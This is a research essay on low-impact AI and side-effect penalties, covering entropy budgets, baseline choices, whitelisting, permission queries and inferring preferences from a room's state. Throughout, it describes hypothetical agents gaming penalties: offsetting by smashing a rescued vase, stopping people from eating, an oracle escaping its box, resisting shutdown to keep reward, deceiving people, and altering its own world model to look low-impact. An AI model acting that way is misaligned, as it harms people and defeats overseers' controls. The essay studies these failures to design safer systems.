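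If the agent adds 1,000 watts in one place and removes 1,000 watts in another, the net change is zero and so is the penalty, even under the rule that gives no credit for reductions.

A designer could instead count increases and decreases separately and add their sizes together. The houses and the agent's new machinery would then both count against it. But the result depends on how finely the designer divides the world. If an agent moves a heater from one room to the next, the change is zero for the house as a whole and twice the heater's output when counted room by room. With very small divisions, every draught counts again, and the problem of chaos returns. A designer could also count only the changes the agent causes, but that has its own difficulties.

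The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates nearly all of it as heat, whether the light falls on wheat or on bare rock. The bodies of 8 billion people give off about 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or about seven millionths of the sunlight absorbed. The Sun's output varies by more than 100 times that fraction, about one part in a thousand, over its eleven-year cycle.

Even seven parts in a million is too high an estimate, because food that nobody eats will mostly rot, and sunlight that no crop absorbs will warm the soil. The heat appears anyway, so in a complete enough account, killing people hardly changes the total and is almost useless as an offset.

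### The entropy cost of looking and remembering

A defender of the entropy limit could argue that these examples leave out the agent. To do deliberate harm, the agent has to observe the world, make plans and remember things, all of which use energy and produce entropy.

An early survey of "reversible agents", which avoid erasing memory by reversing their steps, found that several unavoidable sources of entropy would remain. However, one example in the survey is a robot that searches a maze for food, using four rods to feel for walls, and need not create any entropy if the walls stay where they are. After eating, it can walk back along its path and undo each measurement as it goes, so that at the end it knows that it has eaten but not where.

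To remember the place, the robot must use memory that it will one day have to erase. If a wall moves before the robot comes back, the robot may be unable to undo what it recorded, so it has to use energy to erase the outdated record. The survey predicts that this erasure would be the largest use of energy for an agent in a world like ours, where things change before the agent has finished using what it knows about them.

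The energy and entropy an agent needs to record a fact depend on how surprising the fact is. If the agent gives a fact probability p, recording that it is true takes log₂(1/p) bits on average. A fact that seemed as likely as not takes one bit, while one the agent was already 99% sure of takes about 0.015. Exchanging messages can take very little energy and entropy, because two nearby agents can each keep a record and later reverse the exchange.

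The entropy produced by recording and erasing information limits what an agent can know, but at Landauer's minimum the limit is extremely loose. A video camera might produce 10 million bits per second. With 1 joule per kelvin of entropy, an agent could record and erase the output of a billion such cameras for four months. Today's hardware is far less efficient than that. The survey, written when the waste was falling tenfold every five years, projected less than one wasted bit per logic operation by 2015, which did not happen. If a designer relies on the inefficiency of current chips to limit an agent, a capable agent might be able to weaken that limit by improving the chips.

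The larger problem for the defence is that these unavoidable physical requirements have little to do with harm. To swap two labels, the agent needs only one bit of information, namely which bag is which. To make two strawberries identical down to the cells, it must measure or control many millions of cells. The finished strawberries are also a highly specific arrangement, so the agent must increase entropy elsewhere by at least as much as it reduces it in the fruit. Most kinds of wreckage are not at all specific, so if the requirements differ, they seem to be lower for destruction.

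### What a budget does prevent

An energy limit is still a strong safeguard against enormous construction projects, provided that the agent finds no energy that the limit does not count. Making steel from ore takes roughly 20 million joules per kilogram, so an AI with only the oracle's 100 kilowatt-hours could make about 18 kilograms of steel, enough for 18,000 paperclips. With the same energy and a perfect rocket, it could put around 10 kilograms into orbit.

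Fowler's conjecture, that useful work needs far less entropy than an existential disaster, is broader because it has to hold even for the disaster that needs the least entropy.

A pandemic is a plausible counterexample. Unlike the self-copying machines in the car-painting puzzle, a virus needs no separate energy supply, because it uses the energy of bodies that were already giving off 100 watts each. A fever may raise that by a fifth for a few days. A pandemic's wider effects can also reduce energy consumption. In 2020, Covid-19 killed well over a million people, and world energy consumption fell by roughly 4%. A penalty that counted only increases in energy consumption would have been zero for the year as a whole.

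Fowler's condition also limits decreases, so a fall that large would have violated it if it applied to the entire world. But he applies it to the region around the agent, and a strawberry laboratory could release a virus without any unusual change in its own entropy production. Expanding the region to cover the whole planet would bring back the problem of estimating what would have happened otherwise, and the error in that estimate would surely be much larger than 600 watts.

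Covid-19 shows that harm on a global scale can occur without a rise in energy use, whereas the conjecture depends on the two occurring together. The pandemic was not an existential disaster, and it doesn't prove that one could happen without such a rise.

Fowler also claims that the margin excludes almost all unexpected strategies involving a lot of optimization. This might be true of the number of strategies, since every plan to take over a power grid or build a factory would be excluded. But the agent searches the remaining plans for one that does best at its task, and these include deceiving people, altering records and opening valves outside the region. Fowler presents the margin in the post's title as only a partial solution and suggests combining it with other conditions, which looks much more reasonable than relying on it alone.

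How much protection an energy limit adds depends on what the agent is for. A designer can give a factory robot enough power to do its job but not enough to expand the factory. This doesn't work for an agent that acts by writing messages or code, because a useful message and a disastrous one take about the same amount of energy to send.

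## Does it help to count only the changes the agent itself causes?

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules of heat every second from a surface at roughly 5,800 kelvin. Dividing the heat by the temperature gives about 6.6 × 10²² joules per kelvin of entropy per second, compared with 1 for a 300-watt computer. If a designer penalized an agent for all the entropy the world creates, at a billionth of a billionth of a point for each joule per kelvin, the Sun alone would take 66,000 points a second off the agent's score. The agent would gain far more by putting out the Sun than by doing any ordinary task. An agent that couldn't reach the Sun would have the same reason to shut down power stations.

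The forum reply that raised this scenario offered it partly as a joke, but it has a serious side. A penalty heavy enough to stop the agent from doing harm also stops it from doing anything else, except preventing entropy. Charging only for the extra, with no credit for reductions, removes that incentive:

penalty = β × max(0, entropy created − entropy created in the baseline)

But the formula now requires an estimate of what would happen in a world that never occurs, where the agent does nothing. The reply put the phrase "what would happen if you did nothing" in scare quotes. An agent is a program whose code and inputs determine what it does, and there is no settled account of what it means to ask what would follow if the same program did something else. The reply's writer suspected that any answer would involve subjective choices that have to match the ones people make.

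The agent could still offset the entropy it produces by preventing others from producing entropy, so the reply sketched a further patch based on fault. The agent isn't at fault for anything that would happen even under the null action. The writer declined to go further, because a designer who keeps adding patches is still building an AI that searches for whatever the patches missed.

That is a good reason to distrust the entropy limit, but switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem. A measure that protects vases or future options also has to separate the agent's effects from everything else that happens.

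### What does "doing nothing" mean?

Krakovna and colleagues treat the null action as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty message as the null action for a program that writes text. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use an earlier baseline, a world in which the AI was never turned on.

They also propose a way to make that world well defined. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI almost always starts, but the signal's failure is now a real event with a probability. The AI can therefore estimate what the world would be like if the signal had failed, without anyone having to imagine a program disobeying its own code.

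People who switch on an expensive machine and get no response will probably switch it on again, as Armstrong and Levinstein admit. Or the people might abandon the design and build a different AI, in which case the baseline includes whatever that AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein would also seal the AI in a box so that people outside cannot see whether it has started, rather than to confine it. The two worlds would then differ only through what the AI decides to do.

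### A vase, a plate of sushi and three baselines

This example combines two scenes from Krakovna and colleagues' paper and simplifies the scoring. A robot works beside a restaurant's conveyor belt for 20 steps. A vase on the belt will fall off the end and break at step 4. The belt will also carry a plate of sushi to a diner, who will eat it at step 6. The robot earns 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt, which it can do at step 1. At every step it loses 5 points for each object whose condition (whole or broken, uneaten or eaten) differs from the baseline.

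The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the robot began, with the vase whole and the sushi uneaten. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted, so the vase is broken from step 4 and the sushi is gone from step 6. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the robot had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing for one step.

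The table gives the robot's total score for three plans. In the last plan, the robot puts the vase back on the belt at step 2, and the vase breaks at step 6.

| Baseline | Lift the vase off | Lift the vase off and take the sushi away | Lift the vase off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −25 | 50 | −100 |
| Inaction | −35 | −110 | 40 |
| Stepwise inaction, present step only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
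| Stepwise inaction, run forward in time | 46.4 | 43.1 | 43.1 |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot loses 5 points a step for 15 steps if the diner eats, and it avoids this 75-point penalty by taking the food away, which is called *interference*. The baseline works well where only the agent changes anything, but elsewhere it gives the agent a reason to stop people from eating, moving house or growing up. Naiff and Goel drop it for that reason.

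With the inaction baseline, the robot lets the diner eat, because the sushi would have gone anyway. But an intact vase now counts as a deviation for 17 steps. Keeping it safe earns 50 points and loses 85 in penalties, which is worse than standing still. The robot does best if it rescues the vase, collects its reward and then sends the vase off to be smashed. This is offsetting again, and a lighter penalty doesn't prevent it, because even a very small one makes breaking the vase worthwhile once the robot has the reward. At 1 point per step instead of 5, the robot scores 33 for leaving the vase safe and 48 for breaking it.

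The stepwise baseline removes that incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the baseline is a safe vase. But in its simplest form, this baseline also gives the robot no reason to leave the vase alone, and all three plans score 50. The vase is still whole just after the robot puts it on the belt. By the time it breaks, it would have broken whatever the robot did at that step, so the robot gets no penalty for the breakage. The same goes for the stolen sushi.

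To catch such *delayed effects*, the agent has to compare two predicted futures, one that follows its action and one that follows the null action. It assumes that it does nothing more in either. Researchers call each prediction an inaction rollout. One simple version compares the futures at a single later moment, so it misses everything after that moment. An agent that looks three steps ahead, for example, misses a vase that falls after four steps.

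Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every later moment, and give a difference k steps ahead the weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the weights from the fourth step onwards add up to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The robot therefore loses 5 × 0.66 = 3.3 points immediately if it puts the vase back, and the same if it takes the sushi. It loses 3.6 points for the rescue, because that also changes the vase's future, but it loses them only once. The best plan is now to rescue the vase without putting it back, and to leave the sushi alone.

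Fowler's entropy condition uses the inaction baseline, comparing the region with one in which the agent does not act at all. A designer might switch to the stepwise version to prevent offsetting, but then the agent in the strawberry laboratory could turn on a 500-watt machine every minute without ever exceeding its 600-watt margin, because the machines already running would belong to the baseline. After an hour, it would have 60 machines drawing 30,000 watts, ten times as much as the laboratory drew at the start. A penalty would at least apply to each new machine, but a cap on each step doesn't limit the total.

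### Sometimes the agent should undo its effects

Suppose an agent has to go shopping and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove that penalty. If the measure counts changes in both directions, closing the door adds another penalty, since the vase would have broken by default.

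*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more alarming version. An agent drives along a straight road, and its car keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates. From then on, the collision is what happens by default, so braking does not reduce the agent's penalty and may increase it. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because if the agent had never acted, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian would be unhurt.

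She suggests going back to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for as long as the task stays done. If the restaurant robot earned 6 points for every step the vase was whole, and lost 5 for the deviation, it would leave the vase safe.

This works for the vase, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the agent would then stop receiving reward if somebody switched it off, which gives it a reason to prevent that. Some tasks also have no end point. And a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for completing the task may also outweigh the penalty for harm that comes with it.

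Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that separates the two kinds of undoing. If the designer has a diagram of what causes what, the agent could leave alone everything that follows from reaching its goal, such as the vase being whole, and undo its other effects, such as the door being open. This is plausible for a simple errand, but less reassuring for the agent that paints cars pink with self-copying machines, since the later copies also follow from painting the cars.

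A more modest compromise is to compare a whole plan, over a limited period, with doing nothing for that period. Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is acceptable, and that reversing old changes is more dangerous. If an agent built a footbridge ten years ago, people may since have bought houses on the far side, and removing the bridge would now hurt them.

All of this assumes that doing nothing is safe. When a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving the car would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to work out a different default for every task.

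Rollouts have a related flaw. They assume the agent does nothing after a single action, so they can't account for how a robot that jumps would land. Lindner and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent continues with its current policy.

### When other people react to the agent

The diner would have eaten the sushi whether or not the robot was there. But people often act because of something the agent did. Suppose a robot moves a vase slightly, bringing it within a person's reach, and the person decides to smash it. The vase would have survived if the robot had done nothing, so the breakage counts as the robot's side effect even under the inaction baseline.

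A forum post about this problem calls an agent *clingy* when it limits its own effects and also stops other people from having effects. In the post's example, an agent could light a forest fire, deliberately persuade somebody else to light it, provoke somebody into lighting it without meaning to, or set off a long chain of events that happens to end in a fire. People assign less blame for the later cases, partly because the person involved could not have foreseen the fire, but that reason would not apply to an agent with perfect foresight.

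The post tries to count only the effects the agent itself causes. At each step, the agent compares stopping just after its next action with stopping just before it. An effect counts if it appears only when the agent takes that action and it also happens in the end. Without the last condition, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it would be counted as breaking the vase, because the vase would break if the agent stopped after the push.

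The post's author thought that a rule of this kind could cure clinginess but would create another problem. An agent that isn't penalized for other people's choices can threaten or persuade them into doing its damage, whereas an agent that is penalized for those choices has a reason to take them away. The author knew of no way to distinguish forcing a person at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which the person happens to break it, unless the designer first decided which kinds of influence are acceptable.

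A commenter was less sure that the second half of the dilemma is as bad as it looks. They argued that holding people still is itself an enormous effect, so an agent penalized for human reactions might prefer to influence people as little as possible. That seems right if the measure heavily penalizes immobilizing people. It would not help with an entropy measure, which would barely distinguish a person held in a room from a person sitting in one.

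### If every action changes the weather

The butterfly problem also affects comparisons with inaction. Suppose a disturbance in the air doubles in size every two days. One that starts at a trillionth of the size of a storm will match it after 40 doublings, or 80 days. After that, the storms that occur if a robot waves its arm will differ from those that occur if it keeps still.

A detailed comparison of the two worlds therefore penalizes waving an arm about as much as deliberately causing a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues describe the designer's choice of β as unpleasant. With a large β the agent does nothing, and with a small β it can act, but the measure can't distinguish the damage from the noise.

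They add that the difficulty depends on which actions set off the chaos. If only unusual actions do, such as firing a weapon, little is lost by penalizing them heavily. The problem arises when ordinary actions like walking do too. Better prediction makes this problem worse, as it does for Yudkowsky's agent that learns about gravity.

Deliberate harm through the weather might also need very little energy. A comment on *superintelligence is not omniscience* describes chaotic systems as "steerable" because somebody who knows the exact state of such a system and the laws it follows can direct it with an arbitrarily weak push. No agent knows the atmosphere that well, but a limit on energy use would not stop one that came close.

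Chaos can also combine with offsetting. In the discussion of *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, an early forum post on low-impact AI, one participant imagined asking an oracle whether a certain computer program ever stops. The oracle answers yes, and the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To offset this change, the oracle breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

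The example is deliberately absurd, and another participant replied that predicting a hurricane from a sneeze becomes exponentially harder with each thing the oracle doesn't know precisely. But the incentive the example illustrates is real. The same critic expected an agent penalized for changes to broad features of the world to use technology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and keep history on its expected course.

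### Counting only what the agent can foresee

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of two particular histories. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots and not biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast changed the result, but nobody could have known beforehand how it would affect the vote, so it should count as a small impact.

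The same approach separates the butterfly from the hurricane-steering agent. Say a city has a 2% chance of a hurricane next year. After a robot waves its arm, the chance is still 2%, because the robot can't tell whether the wave made a hurricane more or less likely. If an agent deliberately steers a storm, the chance might rise to 90%, and the measure records a change of 88 percentage points.

The order of the calculation matters, as *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed* explains. Suppose a hurricane will strike exactly one of ten cities, each equally likely, and the agent's movement reshuffles which one. If the agent estimates each city's risk with and without the movement and then subtracts, it gets 10% − 10% = 0 for every city. If it instead estimates how likely the movement is to change which city is hit, it gets 90%, even though it can't name a city that is worse off. Only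 the first method solves the problem. Lindner and colleagues also recommended it, but in 2021 they knew of no impact measure that had implemented it.

Suppose a poison will kill 100 people in a city of a million, and the agent can't predict which ones. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so a measure based on the largest change in any one person's prospects barely registers the harm. Adding the city's total number of deaths to the measure can fix this, since that total rises by 100, but only if the designer has picked the right totals to include.

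An agent penalized only for the effects it foresees also has a reason to avoid learning what its actions would do. It could skip a medical test that would reveal who is vulnerable, or carry out its plans through processes it can't predict. Naiff and Goel worry about a more direct form, in which the agent alters its own model of the world until it predicts that its impact is low. And an agent that keeps learning will foresee more over time, so the penalty for the same action will change even though the harm does not.

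Fowler's reply about chaos is that a reasonably accurate estimate is enough. This works better for entropy than for most measures, because the weather's changes largely cancel out in the total. But a hurricane that hits a city gives off about as much heat as one that hits an empty beach nearby. The total is easy to estimate because it leaves out where the storm goes, which is what the people in the city care about.

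### What the baseline leaves open

A good baseline determines which changes count against the agent, but not how large the penalty for each should be. The robot gets no penalty when the diner eats the sushi, but it can get one for a vase that breaks several steps after the robot put it on the belt. The baseline also doesn't describe how things ought to go, since the default outcome may include a death that the agent could have prevented.

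Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its reward grows with production, and it loses points for every kilogram of waste, compared with a baseline in which the plant is shut. This baseline is reasonable because the plant causes all the waste. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kilograms of oxygen per batch and another releases 1 kilogram of a toxic gas, with equal production. The AI chooses the second reaction because its waste weighs less. Raising the penalty weight β strengthens that preference, until the penalty is so heavy that the plant stops. To make the AI choose the first reaction, the designer has to specify that a kilogram of the toxic gas is worse than a kilogram of oxygen.

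## Can an agent be told which objects and features to leave alone?

The AI running the chemical plant chose the toxic gas because its penalty counted only kilograms. In *object-level preservation*, a designer instead describes the world in the terms people use and penalizes the agent for changing particular things. This relies on *features*, which are properties a program can assign a value to, such as whether a door is open or how many vases are broken.

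Someone has to choose the features and decide which of them may change. Researchers have tried writing a very long list of what the agent must leave alone, listing only the changes it may make, letting it ask, and having it infer the answer from the state of its surroundings. The robot that shuffled a million library books is a good test of all four approaches, because it ruined the collection's order with a trivial physical change and left every book intact.

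### A billion measurements

Armstrong and Levinstein would make the list so long that no single entry matters much. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would want millions or billions of such variables to constrain a superintelligent AI. Two possible worlds count as the same if every variable has the same value in both, even if their atoms are in different places.

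The AI then compares the world in which it starts with the world in which the signal on its wire fails:

R = max | P(V given AI on) − P(V given AI off) |

V is one complete combination of values for all the variables, and the penalty R is the largest difference, for any such combination, between its probability with the AI on and with the AI off. Suppose the only variable records whether the library is in catalogue order. If the chance of that is 99% with the AI off and zero with it on, the penalty is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

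The formula works less well with more variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables that have nothing to do with books, each as unpredictable as a coin flip, have about a million possible combinations. Adding them spreads the 99% over about a million values of V, so the largest gap falls below one in a million, although the robot has done the same damage. The extra variables make the AI's task easier, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein expected them to make it harder.

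The early forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact* adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest. Half of that sum is 0.99 again, however many coin flips the designer includes. But a sum also lets tiny effects accumulate. If an AI nudges the chance of each of a billion independent variables from 50% to 50.01%, half the sum is about 0.998, so the nudges score as badly as wrecking the library. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of their maximum might work, and something between a maximum and a sum does seem necessary.

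Naiff and Goel give a version that compares the variables' values directly, taking the largest difference between the two worlds and averaging it over the ways those worlds might turn out. Coin flips are still a problem, because if they fall independently in the two worlds, at least one of the twenty will almost certainly differ whether or not the robot touches the books. The units also matter. A change of 1 in the number of people alive has to count for far more than a change of 1 pascal in air pressure, and somebody has to decide how much more. Naiff and Goel conclude from the argument about the Earth's orbit that the features must reflect what people care about.

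There is a fair answer to the critic who expected an AI penalized for its impact to hold history on course with massive technology. A task worth at most 1 point cannot justify more than 1 point of extra penalty, so the designer needs a measure on which using massive technology reliably adds more than 1 point of penalty. This answer holds only if the AI cannot also use the technology to keep the penalty low. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take over the world and set every variable to whatever value it liked, but they hope it would have to disturb some of them on the way.

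A long list also blocks effects that people want. News reports about the AI's actions might affect economic policy or later AI research, so even a useful answer could count as a large impact. The designer could start with a very heavy penalty and reduce it until the AI acts, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

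They prefer to exempt the intended effect from the penalty. Suppose an AI must recommend one of a thousand stocks, and a random device makes the choice if the AI never starts. The penalty compares only worlds in which the chosen stock beat all the others. The random device picks that stock one time in a thousand. The AI can make this outcome much more likely, but it must leave the rest of the world as it would be if the device had picked the best stock by luck.

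In another example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and measures its impact as if the other AI were switched off. One correct coordinate is useless alone, so each AI counts as having little impact, but together they hit the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can detect that the other is running.

### A list of permitted changes

*Whitelisting* penalizes every change an agent makes except those on an approved list. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and estimates the probability that each one is a given kind of thing. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that an object is a vase and thinks there is a 5% chance it is a heap of shards. After the robot passes, the probabilities are 5% for a vase and 95% for shards. Ninety percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards", so unless that change is on the list, the robot loses 0.9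 × β, where β is the weight of the penalty.

The agent can learn its list of allowed changes from videos of them. Each entry allows a change in only one direction, so a robot that is allowed to turn dirty plates into clean ones is not allowed to do the reverse. Entries also combine, so if the list allows logs to become planks and planks to become chairs, it allows logs to become chairs.

Whitelisting's inventor tested it in 100 random grid worlds, none larger than five squares by five. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent broke almost none and finished every level when its simulated camera was reasonably reliable, but it failed about ten levels with the noisiest camera. The programmer had already sorted everything in these small worlds into kinds.

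One advantage of a whitelist is that a forgotten entry makes the agent too cautious instead of too bold. For example, an agent that must find the shortest path along blue tiles might paint some red tiles blue. With a whitelist, it gets a penalty for this even if nobody thought of paint, because "red tile to blue tile" isn't on the list.

But the library robot incurs no penalty, because each object is still a book after the shuffle. The inventor gives a similar example, in which an agent passes a powerful magnet over a hard drive. This erases the information on it, but the object is still a hard drive.

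In a more elaborate version, a neural network learns to represent each object as a point in a space, with similar objects close together. The penalty for a change is its distance from the nearest change on the list. This could distinguish a clean book from a torn one without a separate label for each, but it would detect that the books on a shelf had been rearranged only if the space also represented each book's position.

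### Asking before changing anything

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh let the agent ask a person for permission. The agent sorts features into three groups: free features, which it may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features. It treats unknown features as locked until somebody tells it otherwise.

In the paper's example, a robot must turn off a switch quickly. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain something fragile. Asking about every object would exhaust the person's patience, so the robot first finds the *relevant* features, those its best plan would change under at least one possible set of answers. One box and one door are not on the route of any such plan, so the robot never asks about them.

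The agent may still be unable to ask about every relevant feature. Suppose it already knows a slow, safe route. Crossing the carpet would save 6 minutes and going through the door would save 2, but it may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the door and only the carpet is free, it misses a saving of 6 minutes. If it asks about the carpet and only the door is free, it misses a saving of 2. It therefore follows the "minimax regret" rule, which picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, and asks about the carpet.

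Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm found the best question every time and took much less computation than checking every possible question. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features, which gave it 210 possible questions to choose from.

The robot can also distinguish leaving a door open from closing it again afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call a door that the robot closes again *revertible*. Since closing the door takes only one extra step, the robot does better to ask about the carpet than to ask whether it may leave the door open.

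This design has an unusually solid safety argument because the robot changes only what it has permission to change, even if the algorithm uses a rough approximation and asks a poor question. The robot just loses some time. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* extends the approach to a robot that starts without any safe plan. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

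The guarantee covers only features in the agent's description of the world, so a robot that has no feature for the cat won't ask about it. The guarantee also depends on the agent asking, which today's language-model agents do not always do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training such agents on examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained versions learned to ask in new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant.

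### Learning from the state of the room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an agent can infer some of what to leave alone from the state of a room. If a robot finds an intact vase in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been taking care not to break it.

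Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, turns this into a calculation. The robot assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some time. A candidate set of preferences gives each feature a weight, such as −5 for each broken vase. For each candidate, the robot works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the room as it is now:

P(room now | preferences) = sum over all possible pasts of P(that past, ending in this room | preferences)

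It then chooses the preferences that give the highest probability. (The researchers also include a mild starting assumption about the weights.)

In the model, Alice sometimes makes mistakes. She chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so if walking round the vase is worth 4.6 points more to her than walking through it, she walks round it 99 times in 100.

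Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and could have broken or avoided the vase each time. If she didn't care about the vase and had an even chance of breaking it on each crossing, the chance that it would still be whole is 1 in 1,024. If she did care and avoided it 99% of the time, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The intact vase is therefore more than 900 times as likely if she cares. The carpet would look the same whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learns little about whether she does.

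The robot adds these inferred preferences to its task reward. In the first test, it walked round the vase on its way to a door. In the second, which had a toy train running along a track, an agent with a simple penalty for any difference from the starting features immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. Shah and colleagues' robot left the train alone, because a preference about the train's exact location did not help explain the state of the room.

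Inferred preferences can also permit change, or even require it. In another test, one of two batteries was missing and the toy train was still running. The robot concluded that Alice was willing to use batteries to run the train, and it delivered the remaining one. Under general penalties on change, this counted as a side effect. When the robot had no task and found two apples in a basket, it picked more apples. Shah and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of its assigned one.

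In one test, a robot using this method broke a vase. The vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the robot had less information about where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she might have hit the vase, and it avoided the vase. The method would still not protect a vase that was not at risk in any plausible past.

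Oxygen is a more serious case. People need it in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so the robot would not infer that they want it. The robot can also mistake the result of a natural process for a choice. If it doesn't know that dust settles on vases by itself, it may conclude that Alice likes her vases dusty.

These were small grid worlds, and the researchers supplied both the features and the rules for how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to run events backwards. Its agent could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single snapshot of it. This is still far from learning what a household cares about. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) considers this problem using the instruction "prepare an apple", which doesn't specify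 whether to wash or cut the apple or where to put it. It argues that current models fill such gaps with general assumptions instead of evidence about the person they are serving.

### Which features would have saved the library?

The shuffled library shows that the choice of features matters a great deal. The table compares the shuffle with two other changes, and each row assumes that the agent has only one kind of feature.

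| What the agent records | Shuffling the books | Moving every book one shelf along, in order | Replacing a signed copy with a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of each object | no change | no change | no change |
| The exact position of each title | change | change | no change |
| Whether the titles are in catalogue order | change | no change | no change |
| Which physical copies the library owns | no change | no change | change |

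A designer could include all four features, but then moving the books along by one shelf is penalized about as much as shuffling them, because both change the position of nearly every book. If the designer removes exact position so that the agent can shift the books, the agent can also move the whole collection to a warehouse without penalty, as long as it keeps the books in order.

Readers need to find the book they want, and none of these features quite captures that. A robot that locks the front door leaves every book in its place, but readers can't get to them. A robot that shuffles the books but updates the catalogue with each new location does much less harm, since readers lose only the ability to browse. Protecting an object's identity or position is a way of protecting its function, but an object can become useless without changing in either respect, and can stay mostly useful after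 being moved.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) applies the idea of a side effect to unintended changes in what people or other agents know and believe. One of its examples is a household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards, so that nobody knows where anything is. The paper extends an existing method for physical side effects to avoid some of these changes in certain cases, but describes the general problem as an important remaining challenge.

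Features can describe how objects are arranged. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) represents people's preferences with four factors: whether an item fits the space, whether it is easy to reach, whether related things are together, and whether it is where most people would expect it. A robot planner that used participants' own preferences produced arrangements close to theirs. Shuffling the library's books would score badly on at least the last two factors, while moving them all along by one shelf would barely affect those factors.

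Asking permission could also prevent the shuffle if the position of each book is a feature. A million unknown features are too many to ask about, so Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping those that people would treat alike. Grouping is sensible for boxes but risky for books. A librarian would want a rule about the combination of moves, but will probably say yes when asked "May I move this book?" A robot that applies that answer to each of the million books separately then has permission to shuffle them all.

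Learning from the state of the room should work particularly well here. Specifying the order of a million books takes about 18 million bits, so the chance of them falling into catalogue order by accident is about 1 in 2 to the power of 18 million, and somebody must have sorted them. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) makes the same point about a house of cards, which nobody would have built without caring about it. The robot still needs a feature that represents order before it can infer that somebody sorted the books.

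Entropy is more useful here than as a limit, because an unusually orderly arrangement suggests that somebody made an effort. In a forum discussion of Shah and colleagues' method, one participant wondered whether a robot could skip the simulated past and simply avoid increasing entropy, but acknowledged that the owner of a messy desk may know exactly where everything is. One of the method's designers replied that almost everything people want to do increases entropy too, and somebody else pointed to orderly natural things such as ice crystals and anthills.

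### Boundaries around living things

A list of features to protect might include the library's books but omit its readers. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes what an AI should respect in living things without listing their parts. A living system has an interior and a boundary, such as a cell's membrane or a country's border, that approximately separates the interior from its surroundings. Part of the boundary carries influence inwards, as a person's eyes and ears do, and another part carries it outwards, as the hands and voice do. Together, the interior and the boundary make decisions that keep the system going.

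The post measures how much influence gets in without passing through the proper channels, which it calls *infiltration*. The quantity is conditional mutual information, the difference between two entropies:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

H is uncertainty in bits. X is the state of the interior and the outward channels a moment from now, Y is the current state of the surroundings, and Z is the current state of the interior and its boundary. A similar quantity, *exfiltration*, measures what leaks out.

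Suppose a machine flips a coin and, if it lands heads, stimulates a person's brain with a magnetic pulse through the skull. Even a complete description of the person beforehand leaves one bit of uncertainty about what happens inside them. Knowing how the coin landed removes that uncertainty, so the infiltration is one bit. If somebody tells the person how the coin landed, the information arrives through their ears and doesn't count as infiltration.

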